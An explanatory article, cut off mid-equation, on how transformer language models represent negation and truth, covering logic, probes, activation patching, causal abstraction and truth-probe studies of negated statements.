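# How language models represent negation and other logical operators internally

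## What negation is, and how researchers look for it inside a network

Negation turns a claim into its denial, and English expresses it with words such as "not", "no" and "never". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), every human language has negation and no system of animal communication does. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, encounter negation in almost any text of some length. Developers train these networks to predict the next piece of a text, without supplying rules for "not", "and", "or" or "if". Whatever procedure a trained network follows for these words is encoded somewhere in the billions of numbers set during training.

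Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the procedures a network uses by examining its internals. In 2015 and 2016, researchers went through the neurons of an older type of language network by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation, according to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Finding a neuron that responds to "not" doesn't show what the network does with the word. A model may answer questions containing "not" correctly because it applies something close to a logician's rule, or because it has learned associations between words that give the same answers on familiar material and fail elsewhere. Telling which is the case requires knowing what the rule is and what the available tools can detect.

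### Negation in logic

In classical logic, which gives the simplest account of "not", every sentence has exactly one of two truth values, true or false, and negation swaps them. Logicians write "not A" as ¬A. The truth value of ¬A depends only on that of A, so negation is a truth function, an operation that determines the truth value of a compound sentence from the truth values of its parts. Textbook logic also treats "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→) as truth functions, and one table defines all four.

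| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

"Or" is inclusive here, so A ∨ B is true when A and B are both true. The column for "if" fits ordinary speech badly, and *Characteristic truth tables*, a chapter of the Open Logic Project's free textbook on logic, begins its discussion of conditionals by saying that they "are a mess". Negation doesn't have this problem. A second "not" reverses the first, so ¬¬A always has the same truth value as A.

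One can also define "not" by giving rules for reasoning with it. In 1934 Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently published systems of such rules, now called natural deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) explains that many logicians want such a system to have a pair of rules for each logical word. An introduction rule states when one may conclude a sentence containing the word, and an elimination rule states what one may conclude from such a sentence. The rules for negation use an extra symbol, ⊥, for an absurdity, which is a sentence that can only be false.

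- Negation introduction (¬I): if supposing A leads to ⊥, drop the supposition and conclude ¬A.
- Negation elimination (¬E): from A and ¬A, conclude ⊥.
- Double negation elimination (¬¬E), in classical logic: from ¬¬A, conclude A.

Logicians dispute the last of these. Intuitionists, who do not accept that every sentence is either true or false, deny that refuting ¬A proves A. They do accept that ¬¬A follows from A, which requires only the first two rules. Given A, supposing ¬A leads to absurdity (⊥), so ¬¬A follows. Standard systems also include a rule that anything follows from ⊥.

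The remaining words need one line each.

- And: from A and B, conclude A ∧ B; from A ∧ B, conclude A, and likewise B.
- Or: from A alone, or B alone, conclude A ∨ B; from A ∨ B, conclude C if C follows both from supposing A and from supposing B.
- If: if supposing A leads to B, drop the supposition and conclude A → B; from A → B and A, conclude B.

An elimination rule applies only to the main logical word of a sentence. We can't infer "the bar is open" from "if it rains, the match is off and the bar is open", because the "and" is inside a conditional.

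This short proof uses the rules: If the switch is on, the lamp is lit. The lamp is not lit. So the switch is not on. S stands for "the switch is on" and L for "the lamp is lit".

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → L | premise |
| 2 | ¬L | premise |
| 3 | S | supposition |
| 4 | L | from 1 and 3, by the elimination rule for "if" |
| 5 | ⊥ | from 2 and 4, by ¬E |
| 6 | ¬S | from 3 to 5, by ¬I; the supposition on line 3 lapses |

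Neither premise gives any reason to think that the switch is on. The reasoner supposes it on line 3 to see what would follow. Line 6 discharges the supposition, and after that none of lines 3 to 5 can be used to justify a later line. The Open Logic Project's *Basic rules for TFL* (truth-functional logic) shows that without this restriction, a reasoner could prove any sentence from any other. The reasoner therefore has to keep track of which suppositions are in force at each step.

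A reasoner can reach the same conclusion in two other ways. One is to check the truth table, where only one of the four combinations of values for S and L makes both premises true, and S is false in that combination. The other is to use a pattern the reasoner may already know, "from A → B and ¬B, conclude ¬A", which the one-page rule sheet *Natural deduction* lists as a derived rule under the label MT (modus tollens). All three routes end at "the switch is not on", so an observer who sees only the answer cannot tell which one was used. For some philosophers, the route is what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* describes a tradition that locates the meaning of logical words in proof rather than in truth. It descends from Gentzen's remark that the introduction rules act as definitions of the symbols, and that the elimination rules are consequences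 of those definitions. It is a separate question how much of this a network would have to reproduce before one could say that it applies a rule.

### "Not gas" and "solid"

The truth table distinguishes negation from contrariety, which people easily confuse with it. "This is a gas" and "this is not a gas" are contradictories, so exactly one of them must be true. "This is a gas" and "this is a solid" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false, as they are of liquid water.

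A sentence has only one contradictory, up to logical equivalence, but it can have any number of contraries. For example, "this is a solid" and "this is a liquid" are both contraries of "this is a gas". If something is solid, it follows that it is not a gas, but something that is not a gas may not be solid. Contrariety is therefore not a truth function. If "this is a gas" is false, then "this is not a gas" must be true, but "this is a solid" could be true or false.

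In conversation, people often use a negation to assert the opposite. Someone who says "I don't think it will rain" usually means "I think it won't", which is a stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this habit to an unspoken premise: the listener assumes that the speaker has an opinion either way. That leaves two options, so denying one implies the other (A ∨ B and ¬A together imply B). Inferring "solid" from "not a gas" is sound in the same way when the context has already ruled out liquids. Ordinary double negatives behave differently from logical ones for a related reason. "Unhappy" is a contrary of "happy", with indifferent moods in between, so a person can be not unhappy without being happy.

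Natural language has a further complication called scope, the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean either that nobody left or that not everybody did, depending only on the scope of the negation.

### One negated sentence in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a prompt that can illustrate how one works: "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model has to supply the next word, and "mammal" would be right while "frog" would be wrong.

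The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, is one of the two models that Zhou and colleagues studied most closely. Each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "amphibian" is the same with or without "not" in the sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer performs two steps in turn.

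Attention comes first, and it is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each position in the text, a head calculates how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to one. It then transforms the vectors at those positions, averages them by weight and sends the result to the original position. A head never draws on later positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. In the example prompt, a head can therefore carry information from "not" to "amphibian", but not in the other direction. The two can only be combined at "amphibian" or at a later position.

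The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately. It can therefore respond to "not" and "amphibian" jointly only after an attention head has brought information about both words into the same position's vector.

Neither part overwrites the vector it started from. The layer adds the outputs to it, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step as a sum:

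vector after layer *l* = vector before layer *l* + attention output + MLP output

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. An activation is any vector the network computes along the way, including the residual stream and the output of a single component. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position, here the closing "a", by an output matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

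Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can examine what each component contributed to it, and for simple factual prompts these contributions largely explain the answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that in "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" each raise the score of "Italy", and adding the two effects together is enough. Negation is different because "not" can attach to any concept and so favours no particular answer, while "amphibian" on its own favours "frog". The network has to compute a joint effect that neither word has separately. Broadly, Zhou and colleagues found that early heads bring information about "not" to the position of the negated word, heads in the middle layers carry a combined result to the end of the prompt, and later MLPs raise the scores of words that fit. They used the same methods as nearly everyone in the field.

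### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. To build one for negation, an experimenter runs many sentences through the model, half of them with "not", and saves the vector at a chosen position and layer for each. The classifier learns to sort these vectors into negated and affirmative, and the experimenter tests it on sentences left out of the training. Zhou and colleagues did this at the last token of the negated phrase. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions, fitted a direction to separate the two groups, and could tell negated from affirmative prompts almost perfectly by layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B. That token enters the network with the same vector in both versions, so whatever the classifier picked up must have reached that position through attention.

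Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for truth gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and 0 means it separates them perfectly but ranks them the wrong way round. This reversal can happen when researchers train a probe on affirmative sentences and test it on negated ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example rose by 1, the AUROC would stay at 0.89, but a cut-off at 0.5 would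 now class all six statements as true.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. Attention heads might routinely copy "not" onto neighbouring words without any later component using the copy, and a probe would still find it. Research from 2016 to 2019 catalogued much of what can be read from a network's activations, but Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information alone. In the negation experiments, a probe can read "not" at the negated word by layer 4. When Zhou and colleagues intervened on the model, however, they found that its answers depended on attention near layer 14, at the end of the prompt, which the probe alone would not have revealed.

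The interpretation of a probe's results also depends on what the probe itself can compute. A statement is true if the bare claim holds and there is no "not" in front of it, or if the claim fails and there is one. On a plot with the claim's truth on one axis and the presence of "not" on the other, these four cases form the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the true statements from the false ones. A linear probe therefore cannot work out whether a statement is true if it finds only those two separate facts in the activations. A probe with a hidden layer could, but the experimenter would then have trained the probe to negate and learned little about the model. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes. However, a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form the probe misses.

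The logit lens requires no training. It takes a vector from the middle of the model, such as the output of the attention heads at layer 14, and applies the output matrix that normally turns the final vector into word scores. The result is a ranked list of the words that vector alone would promote or suppress. Zhou and colleagues used the lens to find that when the prompt contains "not" and "gas", attention outputs in the middle layers promote "solid". These outputs also promote "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for places not located near the ocean.

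These lists are suggestive but easy to over-read. The output matrix fits the vectors of the last layer, and a vector from a middle layer may be in a form that only later layers convert into anything like a word. Someone also has to judge whether the words at the top of the list relate to the concept. Negation is harder still because English has words for "solid" and "liquid" but no everyday word for everything that is not a gas, so a lens that returns only single tokens will tend to return contraries. "Solid" at the top of the list is equally compatible with a network that has computed the contradictory "not gas", of which solids are the most familiar instance, and one that has gone straight from "gas" to a stock opposite.

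### Patching and ablation

Researchers test whether a network uses an activation by changing it and checking the effect on the answer. Activation patching uses a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the presence of "not". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method as storing activations from one run and inserting some of them into a later one. Zhou and colleagues used a variant called path patching. They ran the affirmative prompt and the negated prompt and recorded the attention outputs at the last token. Then they ran the negated prompt again, replacing the attention outputs of a few neighbouring layers (such as 12 to 14) with those from the affirmative run and holding the attention weights in all other layers fixed. They measured the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. A patch flipped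 the result if, for example, "mammal" had scored higher than "frog" before it and "frog" scored higher after it. A high rate of flips indicates that the patched layers are important.

A flip after patching is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the activation affects the output, but it doesn't show exactly what caused the change. The patch removes whatever the negated prompt had put in those layers and adds whatever the affirmative prompt had put there, and Zhou and colleagues note that it is hard to separate the two effects. The patched run also combines activations in a way that no real text would produce, and this mismatch may affect the output as well as the content does. A patch that changes nothing is only weak evidence that the activation doesn't matter, since another component may do the same job. Zhou and colleagues replaced several layers at a time for this reason.

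In ablation, the experimenter switches a component off, importing nothing in its place, and observes what the output loses. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, which can leave later layers with vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Zhou and colleagues devised a milder version called Attention Sink. It restricts a head at the last token to attending to that token and the first one, a start marker without content, so that the head can't bring in anything from the rest of the prompt. In the six model families they tested, between 64 and 80 per cent of the last token's attention already went to those two positions, which is some reason to think that the restriction doesn't disrupt the whole model. When they applied it to a few layers at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply if the restricted layers were around layer 14. Path patching pointed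 to the same middle region.

Such a fall shows that the model needs those layers to answer, but not that they handle negation in particular. The model would need a head that only carried "amphibian" to the end of the prompt just as much, whether the sentence was negated or affirmative. An experimenter who tested only negated sentences could easily mistake that head for the place where the network computes "not".

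## What would count as implementing a logical rule

A model could answer every question on a negation test correctly using any of several mechanisms, which differ in how well they generalize beyond the test. This section distinguishes four.

The model may have only *stored pairs* of inputs and outputs. One pair marks "a frog is not an amphibian" as false, another marks "a frog is not a reptile" as true, and so on for every sentence common enough in the training text. Such a model does well on familiar sentences but has no basis for judging new ones.

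A *local operation* computes something, but only for some concepts. The same mechanism might turn "not gas" into "solid" and "not hot" into "cold", even in sentences that never occurred in training. It fails when a concept has no standard opposite, as with "not a Tuesday", or when the opposite is only one of the possibilities, since something that is not a gas could also be a liquid.

A network that computes the *truth function* for negation reverses a claim's truth value, whatever the claim is about, so "not a Tuesday" presents no difficulty. But it needs a truth value as input, and in reasoning there often isn't one. In the proof about the lamp, for instance, the reasoner only supposes that the switch is on. An *inference rule* in the full sense is a transition between judgements that works for suppositions as well as accepted claims. A network that had one would need some record of which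 claims are currently only suppositions.

These possibilities are listed roughly in order of increasing generality, but a system can have a later one without an earlier one. A proof-checking program applies the rules for negation perfectly, including under supposition, but contains no information about whether frogs are amphibians. A network can also combine several of these possibilities, for instance by using stored pairs for common facts and a local operation for the rest.

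### A truth function with one bend in it

A truth function for "not" takes very little machinery. Let *a* be 1 if the core claim of a sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and let *n* be 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't. The truth value of the whole sentence is then

*a* + *n* − 2·ReLU(*a* + *n* − 1)

where ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard non-linear function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The formula gives the right value in all four cases.

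| Sentence | *a* | *n* | ReLU(*a* + *n* − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frog is an amphibian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1, true |
| A frog is a reptile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0, false |
| A frog is not an amphibian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0, false |
| A frog is not a reptile | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1, true |

No purely linear formula can do this, for the same reason that a linear probe can't. Any such formula has the form *p* + *qa* + *rn*, with fixed numbers *p*, *q* and *r*. Its results for the two true sentences are *p* + *q* and *p* + *r*, which add up to 2*p* + *q* + *r*. Its results for the two false sentences are *p* and *p* + *q* + *r*, which add up to the same total. The right answers add up to 2 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. Using a cut-off to separate true from false doesn't help, because the two totals would still have to differ. A network therefore needs a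 non-linear step, which in a transformer can come from an MLP or from the way attention heads calculate their weights.

When *n* is 0, the formula returns *a* unchanged, and when *n* is 1, it returns 1 − *a*. This also works when *a* is between 0 and 1, so negating a claim with a score of 0.7 gives 0.3. Feeding the result back in with another "not" returns the original *a*, as double negation should. To apply both "not"s in a single pass, a network would need a second copy of the step in a later layer, or some way of counting the "not"s first.

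A lookup table that lists whole sentences could agree with the formula on all 1,000 claims in a set, using 2,000 entries, one for each claim and one for its negation. But once a network has a value of *a* for a 1,001st claim, the formula also gives the value of its negation, while the table has no entry for it. If new information changes a claim from true to false, the formula automatically makes its negation true. Correcting the claim's entry in the table leaves the negation's entry unchanged, so both sentences are listed as false.

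A four-row table with inputs *a* and *n* would be as general as the formula, because neither depends on what the claim is about. Whether the system stores answers for sentences or for truth values matters more than whether it uses arithmetic or a table.

The formula starts from the value of *a*, and most of the knowledge that a question requires goes into finding that value. A model that wrongly treats "a frog is an amphibian" as false will give a wrong answer about the negation even if it negates perfectly. Researchers who count only correct answers will mark this as a failure of negation. But if the model calls the statement false and its negation true, those two wrong answers are better evidence for a truth function than one right answer would be.

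### One state behind many answers

Philosophers faced a similar problem about human speakers well before large language models. A linguist can write down rules from which the meaning of every sentence in a language follows, but speakers usually cannot state those rules, and a list of sentences with their meanings would fit the same behaviour. Gareth Evans proposed a way to decide between the rules and the list in 1981, and *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out and criticises his proposal.

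Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. One theory of a speaker's competence lists 100 separate entries, one for each sentence. Another has an entry for each name, an entry for each predicate and a principle for combining them. The theories agree about every sentence, but for Evans they imply different causes of the speaker's reactions. If the speaker tacitly knows the compositional theory, there are 20 underlying states, one for each word. Any reaction to a sentence involves two of these states, and each state helps to explain the reactions to ten sentences. If the speaker tacitly knows the list instead, there are 100 states, one for each sentence.

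Suppose a speaker understands ten claims and their ten negations. A speaker who stores each sentence separately needs 20 internal states. With a rule for "not", the speaker needs only 11, one for each claim and one for "not", and the state for "not" helps explain the response to all ten negations. Evans thought that the way speakers learn and lose sentences would provide evidence of whether they have the rule. A speaker with the rule should understand the negation of a newly learned claim without further teaching, and damage to the state for "not" should affect all ten negations together.

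According to Evans, tacit knowledge of a semantic rule differs from belief because it serves only to produce and understand sentences. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous might avoid it, hide it from their children or put it in an enemy's tea, depending on what else they believe and want. Whether a chatbot can recite the truth table for "not" is therefore irrelevant to whether it tacitly knows the rule.

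Wright raised two objections that also apply to networks. The first is that evidence about learning and loss reveals the causal structure behind a speaker's abilities but doesn't by itself show that this structure has to do with meaning. One could describe the same structure by keeping the list and adding that a single physical state supports all the sentences containing a given word. The second is that the compositional theory has 21 entries, but Evans provided only 20 states, with none for the principle that combines a name with a predicate. An experimenter studying how a network handles "not" is interested in the same kind of principle, the operation that combines "not" with a claim.

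*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post, describes a case Martin Davies constructed in 1987 in which the evidence from loss misleads. A speaker has the list of 100 entries, stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two types of nutrient. When the supply of a nutrient fails, the speaker loses sentences in the same pattern as someone who has forgotten a word. But the entries are separate, and the supply that connects them has nothing to do with what they contain. Davies therefore added a test of revision. If a system has a single state for a word, changing what that state contributes should correspondingly change the interpretation of every sentence containing the word. The blog post casts doubt on whether this test is enough, since nobody has ruled out a similar case in which the evidence from revision misleads.

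The case shows a limit of ablation. If switching off a component spoils every negated answer, the component may hold the rule, or it may, like a nutrient supply, provide something that many separate entries need to work. Patching the component and checking whether all the answers change as the rule predicts comes closer to Davies's test of revision.

Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, but *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that transformers can meet his conditions for it, including what he called causal systematicity, which is roughly Evans's demand for a common cause. If that is right, a transformer can have a rule for "not", and experiments on particular models are needed to find out whether they do.

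### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction turns this demand for the right causal structure into a mathematical condition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts with causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. The formula for "not" is a small causal model whose variables are *a*, *n* and the verdict on the whole sentence. A neural network is a very large causal model whose variables are its activations.

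To compare them, one needs a mapping τ that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a mapping ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(network after *i*)) = Run(algorithm after ω(*i*))

where Run means letting a model compute its values. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. A lookup table over whole sentences may give the same outputs as the formula for "not", but it has no separate state for *a* that one could change, and so it fails the condition under any straightforward mapping.

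Researchers usually test the condition with interchange interventions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines an interchange intervention as running a model on a base input with some of its variables set to the values they would have had on a source input. On a network, this is a form of activation patching. Causal abstraction adds a prediction of the result, because researchers can make the same swap in the algorithm and see what should happen.

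The base sentence is "a frog is not an amphibian", and the right answer is "false". An experimenter suspects that some vector in the network holds *a*, but it might hold *n* or the final answer instead. The table lists the answer each hypothesis predicts when the experimenter replaces that vector in the base run with the corresponding vector from another sentence.

| Source of the new vector | If it holds *a* | If it holds *n* | If it holds the verdict |
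|---|---|---|---|
| A frog is a reptile | true | true | false |
| A frog is not a reptile | true | false | true |
| A frog is an animal | false | true | true |

No single swap can distinguish the hypotheses, but each hypothesis implies a different pattern of answers across the three swaps. If the vector played no part, the answer would stay "false" every time. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

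The vector is hard to find. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a network receives four objects and must decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. In a network built by hand, two neurons can be reserved for the first pair, computing ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are 0 exactly when the objects are the same, so together these neurons represent the variable "the first pair match". Networks that learned the task from examples had no such dedicated groups of neurons. The researchers found the expected algorithm only after rotating the space of activations, so that a variable corresponded to a combination of many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents their method, distributed alignment search, which adjusts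 the rotation until swaps in the rotated space have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

If a network passes 95 per cent of the swaps, it may implement the rule and sometimes malfunction, or the rule may only approximate what the network does. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that a network that reasoned properly would be implementing symbolic rules, while Paul Smolensky held that such rules describe a network only approximately. The result on pairs of objects partly supports each side. Some researchers had argued that only a symbolic system could generalise on tasks of that kind, but a trained network did so, and a symbolic algorithm could be recovered from its activations. However, the algorithm's variables were spread across neurons, as Smolensky and other connectionists of the 1980s had led people to expect.

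Geiger and colleagues discuss imperfect matches. If a network departs from a simple algorithm on one input, a more complicated algorithm that includes that exception will match it perfectly, and strictly speaking the network implements the complicated one. They still see reasons to prefer the simple one. It may predict better, and some larger system may treat the exception as an error and correct it. We can also say that the network got that input wrong only by comparing it with the simple algorithm. For "not", I would keep the score as it is and also look at where the failures occur.

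If a model's failures occur across all subjects, mostly in long sentences, that would suggest it computes a truth function that sometimes doesn't receive its inputs. Failures mainly on concepts without a standard opposite would suggest a local operation instead.

### When every network matches every algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation, which is a linear mapping, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

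- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No layer loses information, so that different inputs always lead to different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, for the algorithm's variables to fit into it.
- The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions is far-fetched. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption about information, if we ignore numerical rounding. The assumptions also make it fairly clear why the theorem holds. If a layer's activation still identifies the whole input, a sufficiently complex mapping can recover that input and compute what the algorithm would output after a swap. It can then select an activation that makes the remaining layers produce that output, so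 the network only has to pass on an answer the mapping has already computed.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They tried to match the models to an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear mapping, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. Someone relying on that score alone would wrongly conclude that an untrained model had a procedure for working out who received the mango.

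Restricting the mapping to linear functions gave more sensible results. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the ability to do the task began to appear around training step 3,000. The best non-linear mapping scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, while the linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings. Their linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it too may have learned part of the answer. The dilemma in their title is that a linear mapping may miss information the network encodes in some other form, but without the restriction there is no principled limit on how complex the mapping can be.

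Geiger and colleagues reply by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that even a contorted mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, since the mapping tells us how to control the network. One of their own examples makes this harder to accept. A circuit for the task with two pairs computes whether the first pair match and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never computes whether the second pair match, but we can derive that from the other two results, so under a suitable mapping the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair in turn. Geiger and colleagues grant that we might not want to explain the circuit's success by that algorithm. An explanation should also predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, so the mapping has to pick out states that the system uses to process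 those inputs.

Simplicity matters on this view because a simple mapping is less able to compute the rule itself. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues interpret the wider evidence differently and think some concepts are non-linear. A linear mapping is therefore a reasonable first choice, but if it fails, the result is as inconclusive as when a linear probe fails.

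Generalisation is the more demanding requirement, and how demanding it is depends on the test sentences. The non-linear mappings of Sutter and colleagues worked on held-out sentences when the names had appeared in training, but failed when the names were new. A corresponding test for negation would fit a linear mapping on sentences about animals, then perform the same swaps, without refitting, on sentences about chemistry or geography. If the predictions held, neither stored pairs nor a mapping that had memorised the animals could easily explain the result. If they failed, the experimenter would still have to find out whether the network's operation was limited to sentences about animals or only the mapping was.

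## Truth probes and negated statements

If a network computes the truth function for "not", some state in its activations should separate true sentences from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain "not". Researchers have looked for such a state with truth probes. Early probes worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones, and much of the evidence on this question comes from attempts to explain that failure.

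In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement, such as "The giant anteater is a fish", is true. They used two open 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a separate classifier for each of five layers, from the 16th to the last. Each was a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which re-implements the method, the input is the activation at the statement's final token. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, so a classifier could not succeed by learning one topic's vocabulary. The classifiers' accuracy was high, which suggested that the models represent whether a statement is true.

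Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the classifier on negated statements in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), and it failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) points out that all the training statements were affirmative. A classifier with hidden layers can combine the truth of a claim with the presence of "not", but this one had no reason to learn the combination from affirmative statements alone.

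The classifier may have failed because the models have no state that tracks truth across both kinds of sentence. Or the models may have such a state, but the classifier missed it because an easier feature worked equally well on the training data.

### Training on statements and their negations

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote sets of simple statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and made a negated copy of each set by inserting "not". They also included number comparisons, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y".

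A probe trained to detect truth could instead be detecting how probable the text is. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about the English meanings of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. The reversal makes sense because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. A probe that had learned to recognise probable text would therefore do well on affirmative statements and worse than chance on negated ones.

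Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using 10,000 passages with no factual content that each ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The probe classified the Spanish translations accurately but fell below chance on some of the sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. So the models have a linear feature for plausibility, and a truth probe trained on affirmative statements could pick it up.

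Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose where to probe. Their prompt gave two statements labelled true or false, then a third for the model to label, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a run that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations affected the answer. The first was at the city's name. The second was at the end of the prompt and already encoded the answer. The third was at the last word and full stop of the statement, and they interpreted it as holding information about the whole statement. Most later work on truth probes also reads the activation at the final token.

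Their simplest probe, the mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of false statements from that of true ones and uses the resulting vector as its truth direction, a direction along which true and false statements separate. They compared probes trained on affirmative statements about cities with probes trained on those statements and their negations. Adding the negations improved accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes now worked on negated statements about Spanish translations. The training data contained no statements about translations, so the improvement did not come simply from memorising which negated statements about cities were true.

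Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models use these directions by shifting activations along them. The prompt gave two labelled translations and a third for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. They measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, and expressed the change as a share of the gap between true and false statements. Suppose this difference averages −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones. If the shift raises the average for false statements to +0.4, the change is 1.2 out of a gap of 1.6, so the effect is 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with as much confidence as it labels true ones.

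| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

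Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, found directions that classified about as well as the mass-mean ones but often changed the smaller model's answers much less. Adding negated statements to the training data raised nearly every figure. These effects are large, but they provide little evidence about negation because the models labeled only affirmative statements. Truth and plausibility nearly coincide on such statements, and the last row shows that even a direction learned from text with no factual content can change the answers a lot.

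### Two directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark had shown that training on both kinds of sentence helps, but not why. A model might have a single truth direction that affirmative data fail to isolate, or one direction for affirmative sentences and another for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues proposed an equation that accounts for the earlier results. They use the term polarity for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and write the activation at a statement's final token as

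activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

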